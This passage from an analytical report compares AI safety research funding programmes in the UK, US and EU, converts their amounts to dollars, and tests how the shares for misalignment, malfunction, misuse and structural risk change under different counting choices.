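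The only total available for the Challenge Fund is the UK government's announced figure, a "£5 million programme". The official notice on Contracts Finder gives the fund's value as £50,000 to £200,000, which is the range for a single grant, so a total compiled from such notices would count the whole fund as one small project. The notice, last edited in October 2025, shows no awards. Under the terms in the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the Institute pays monthly in arrears, and only after researchers have reported on their milestones, so even a list of awards would not show how much it had paid.

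The Alignment Project's £27 million is the hardest figure to classify because the UK AI Security Institute first described it as "available" and later, on the fund's home page, as "awarded". Another version of the home page describes the project as "a global fund of over £27 million", which could mean either.

The Institute was still planning a second round when it called the money available, so it may have kept some back. If it had kept back a third, the first round would have come to £18 million and the mean award to £300,000 instead of £450,000. The calculations below treat the full amount as awarded because the later wording is more specific. Some of it may not be cash, since the Institute said the funding supports computing as well as people's time.

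### The programmes side by side

The table converts all amounts to US dollars so that the programmes can be compared. MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026) reports a $7.5 million gift that the British government valued at £5.6 million, which implies a rate of $1.34 to the pound. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used the same rate in October 2026. The euro rate of $1.15 is an assumption.

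| Programme | Original amount | Stage | US$ million | Awards | Mean award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, round 1 | $10.9m | Awarded | 10.9 | 11 | $991,000 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, round 2 | $10m | Announced | 10.0 | 9 planned | $1.1m planned |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £4m | Awarded | 5.4 | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | Announced | 6.7 | Unpublished | Unknown |
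| Alignment Project | £27m | Awarded, on the later wording | 36.2 | 60 | £450,000 |
| Assessing general-purpose AI | €7m | Announced, winners chosen | 8.1 | 2 | €3.5m |
| SecureAI | €21.2m | Announced | 24.4 | About 5 planned | €3m–€4m planned |
| AI Office contract | €9.08m | Tendered, some winners known | 10.4 | 6 lots | €1.5m |

AI Forge is missing because DARPA has not published a total budget or any awards.

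The mean awards differ so much that a programme's share of the projects can be far from its share of the money. The Alignment Project, the first NSF round and the systemic grants together funded 91 projects. The systemic grants account for 22 per cent of those projects but 10 per cent of the money, while the NSF's 11 projects account for 12 per cent of the total and 21 per cent of the money. A Horizon grant is larger than any of these, at about $4 million, but a consortium shares it.

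### From totals to shares

The simplest way to divide the money is to assign each programme to one class of risk and count only what was awarded. This puts the Alignment Project under misalignment, the NSF's first round under malfunction, and the systemic grants under structural risk. These assignments are unofficial, and the one for the systemic grants is the weakest because "systemic" described a kind of protection rather than a class of risk. The calculation excludes the Challenge Fund because its awards are unpublished.

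In millions of dollars, the amounts are:

*Misalignment: 27 × 1.34 = 36.18*

*Malfunction: 10.90*

*Structural risk: 4 × 1.34 = 5.36*

*Total: 36.18 + 10.90 + 5.36 = 52.44*

Dividing each amount by the total gives the shares:

*36.18 / 52.44 = 69.0%; 10.90 / 52.44 = 20.8%; 5.36 / 52.44 = 10.2%*

The exchange rate makes little difference. At $1.25 to the pound, misalignment's share would be 68 per cent.

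The next table shows how the shares change when one choice changes at a time. Each row starts from the first one, except that the SecureAI row keeps the EU contract. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Calculation | Total (US$ million) | Misalignment | Malfunction | Structural risk | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three awarded programmes | 52.4 | 69% | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| With the NSF's second round as planned | 62.4 | 58% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
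| Without the known private money | 42.4 | 68% | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| With the AI Office contract | 61.6 | 62% | 18% | 11% | 9% |
| With the contract and SecureAI | 86.0 | 44% | 13% | 8% | 35% |
| With Horizon's "trustworthy AI" money | 307.5 | 12% | 86% | 2% | 0% |

The Philadelphia meeting is strong evidence that the NSF almost certainly made second-round awards, but the amount is only a planned figure. Including it lowers misalignment's share from 69 to 58 per cent, a bigger change than removing the private money or adding the EU contract. A careful estimate should therefore give both percentages.

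The known private money is OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project and Open Philanthropy's $5 million for the NSF. The table subtracts only half of the $5 million, because the total includes only one of the NSF's two rounds. Removing the private money barely changes the categories' shares, because both programmes lose a little over a fifth of their money.

That result depends on ignoring the Alignment Project's other private backers, most of whose contributions are unpublished. The two NSF rounds would come to $20.9 million, or $15.9 million (£11.9 million at the same exchange rate) without Open Philanthropy. If governments supplied less than £11.9 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, which is quite possible with so many private backers, malfunction would receive more public money than misalignment. The claim that misalignment came first is therefore safer for the programmes'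 total money than for public money alone.

The totals include the EU contract, divided by its reported lot budgets. The lots on weapons, cyber offence and manipulation count as misuse, the lot on loss of control as misalignment, and the sociotechnical lot as structural risk. The lot for the testing interface is left out because it covers several risks. If loss of control were counted as malfunction, as in the international report, the shares would change to 59 per cent for misalignment and 21 per cent for malfunction. A total limited strictly to grants would exclude the contract.

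Adding just one topic, SecureAI, raises the share for misuse from 9 to 35 per cent, if attacks on AI systems count as misuse. SecureAI still has no announced awards, so this row combines promised money with committed money. Even so, it shows that the zero for misuse in the first row comes from the choice of programmes and doesn't mean that governments funded no research on misuse.

The €221.8 million for "trustworthy AI" from the January 2026 calls is worth about $255 million, nearly five times the combined value of the three awarded programmes. Classifying it as malfunction, the class closest to the usual meaning of "trustworthy", cuts misalignment's share of the funding from 69 to 12 per cent. The share would also be 12 per cent if "trustworthy AI" had its own class. No other choice in the table has as large an effect.

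Only a fraction of the money has to count for the order to change:

*(36.18 − 10.90) / 1.15 = €22.0 million*

That is 9.9 per cent of the €221.8 million. None of the topic titles mentions safety, so the titles alone give no reason to count even that much. But someone who read all the topic texts could plausibly judge that a tenth of the work was about reliability, which would put malfunction slightly ahead. Misalignment's first place therefore depends on excluding research that makes AI safer only as a by-product. The NSF excluded such work from its own call, which is a reasonable precedent for doing so here.

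Structural risk's share of the money is the most stable result. It is between 2 and 13 per cent in every row, even though the calculation tends to overstate it.

The shares also depend on which other programmes are counted. Adding the £5 million Challenge Fund would give misalignment 61 per cent if none of the fund went to misalignment research and 73 per cent if all of it did. A larger omission is Safeguarded AI, which Transformer contrasted with the Alignment Project. It is worth £59 million (about $79 million), more than the three awarded programmes combined. Counting it as misalignment research would raise that category to 88 per cent, while counting it as malfunction research would put malfunction first with 68 per cent. ARIA, which funds Safeguarded AI, is a public funder, so the omission reflects a choice of which programmes to compare, not a judgement that the work isn't about safety.

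### Sorting programmes instead of projects

Assigning a whole programme to one class hides the differences among its projects, most of all in the systemic grants. Only four of the 20 systemic projects had structural risk as the first choice in the earlier sorting. At £200,000 each, those four come to £0.8 million, so counting by project would lower structural risk from 10 per cent of the combined total to 2 per cent. Misuse would rise from zero to almost 3 per cent.

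The error is smaller for the NSF, whose projects were more alike. The Harvard project on generative AI was the only first-round project whose main property was unintended objectives. Counting it as misalignment, at the mean award, would move about $991,000 and change the overall shares to 71 per cent for misalignment and 19 per cent for malfunction.

Some projects fit two classes. According to the NSF's summary, the UCLA and Illinois award covers both unexpected failures and human values, so an estimator could count all of it under malfunction or split it equally between malfunction and misalignment. Splitting it would move about $495,000 to misalignment, less than 1% of the combined total.

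Such projects make little difference individually, but they add up when they fill a programme. The next table applies both rules to the systemic grants. It uses each project's first choice and close alternative from the earlier sorting and assumes £200,000 per project.

| Class | Whole project to first choice | Split equally with close alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 6 projects, £1.2m | 5.5 projects, £1.1m |
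| Misuse | 5 projects, £1.0m | 3 projects, £0.6m |
| Misalignment | 4 projects, £0.8m | 2 projects, £0.4m |
| Structural risk | 4 projects, £0.8m | 8 projects, £1.6m |
| Unclear or no class | 1 project, £0.2m | 1.5 projects, £0.3m |

Splitting projects equally between their first-choice category and a close alternative doubles structural risk's total and moves it to first place, because it was the alternative for ten projects. Neither rule is correct in general, because assigning a project wholly to one category ignores its work on the other, while an equal split counts even a passing mention as half the project. The choice hardly affects the combined totals, since the systemic grants are a tenth of the money, but it changes which category received the most British systemic safety money.

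### Double counting

Joint projects are easy to count more than once. The NSF let collaborating universities submit separate proposals, which can lead to a separate award for each university. Of the first round's 11 projects, five involve one university, five involve two and one involves three, for a total of 18 university shares. If each share has its own award, a database search would find 18 awards with a mean of about $606,000, instead of 11 projects with a mean of $991,000.

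When a project has a separate record for each university, the total is correct as long as each record contains only that university's part. Attaching the whole project's value to every record counts the same money more than once. If every project had received the mean award, this error would make the round appear to cost $17.8 million, 64 per cent too much, and would raise malfunction's share of the total from 21 to 30 per cent. For example, Augusta University's research database lists its project with Nebraska under the project's full title, so a search by university would find the project at both. Matching titles after removing "Collaborative Research" catches most of these duplicates.

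International programmes create the same problem at a larger scale. Brooks counts the four Canadian grants in both the Alignment Project and the 16 projects of Canada's own research programme, so adding the two programmes together would count C$660,000 twice. If the four grants were paid from the same £27 million but are not among the British total of 60, the mean award across all 64 would be about £422,000.

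Private contributions can also be counted twice. Open Philanthropy's $5 million is part of both total philanthropic giving and the NSF programme's total, so anyone adding government spending to philanthropy for a worldwide figure has to subtract it once.

### Missing amounts for individual projects

Using the mean award for every project is a stopgap. The NSF capped its smaller Foundation projects at $800,000, so the mean of $991,000 must be too high for all of them. Mallon reports that the University of Pennsylvania won one project in each size category, so using the mean for both would overstate the smaller award and probably understate the larger one.

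The range is much wider in the Alignment Project, where the largest possible grant is 20 times the smallest. Three of its 60 projects are 5 per cent of the total number, but could have received between £150,000 and £3 million, or 0.6 to 11 per cent of the fund. Counting projects by discipline could therefore give a badly wrong picture of how the money was divided, especially if theorists needed small grants and experimenters needed large ones to pay for computing power.

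American researchers could fix much of this, because USAspending lists the amounts committed and paid for individual grants. For the British programmes, the Institute would have to publish the amounts. It already lists the projects, so one more column would show the amounts awarded, though not the amounts paid.

### Outside estimates of public spending

No independent estimate seems to divide public AI safety funding by class of risk, and the available totals cover different things. The funding criterion in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* gives no amounts, so a country with one small programme and a country with a large budget can both meet it.

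*Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page by EA Crux Project, estimates that governments spent $100 million to $200 million on AI safety in 2025. It puts spending by the leading AI companies at $400 million to $700 million, by philanthropists at $150 million to $250 million and by universities at $50 million to $100 million. Governments would therefore account for around 15 per cent of the total. The government figure includes technical standards from NIST, model evaluations by the British institute and military work.

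The three awarded programmes come to about $13 million a year if spread evenly over 2023 to 2026, which is 7 to 13 per cent of the wiki's figure for governments. Much of the gap comes from counting only grants to outside researchers, which excludes other safety spending such as salaries for government staff who test models. The gap also reflects programmes missing from the calculation, such as Safeguarded AI, and any error in the wiki's estimate.

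Another page from the same wiki shows how much a total depends on what it includes. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* lists $10 million for the US institute, $100 million for the British one, $50 million for Canada and more than €100 million for implementing the EU's AI Act. Together that is about $275 million. Yet in a comparison with company spending, the page lists "public sector safety research" at roughly $10 million. The larger sum includes regulation and multi-year budgets, while the smaller one apparently covers only research. Neither page is strong evidence, and the second should not be used as a source for an annual total.

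An older method uses data on individual grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* refines earlier estimates of total spending with this data. The method works well for a foundation that publishes the amount of every grant, but less well for the British institute, which has published the projects but not the amounts.

The definition will matter even more for estimates that include 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October. That is three times the value of the three awarded programmes. The institute will use it for testing, research and technical standards, but the Treasury doesn't specify how much, if any, will go to grants. The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for finding weaknesses in computer systems and £60 million for cyber defence.

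Classing the biosecurity money as research on misuse would raise that category's share of the combined total from zero to 81 per cent. This would be hard to defend, because part of the money is for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and part is for medical countermeasures that would also be useful against a natural epidemic. The "trustworthy AI" problem recurs here, because the total combines a large budget for using AI well with a small one for making AI safe.

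By any of these definitions, the sums are small compared with overall spending on AI. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* estimates that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. The planned $10 million a year for the NSF's safety programme would have been 0.3 per cent of that.

Philanthropic totals also vary with the definition. Transformer's estimate of about $12 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024 covers only technical alignment and oversight, while the wiki's $150 million to $250 million for 2025 covers all philanthropic funders and includes policy work and training new researchers. According to Bengio and colleagues, the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on AI resilience is only part of what the pledge covers. The foundation has not said how much will go to that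 work, so the pledge counts only loosely as announced funding for it.
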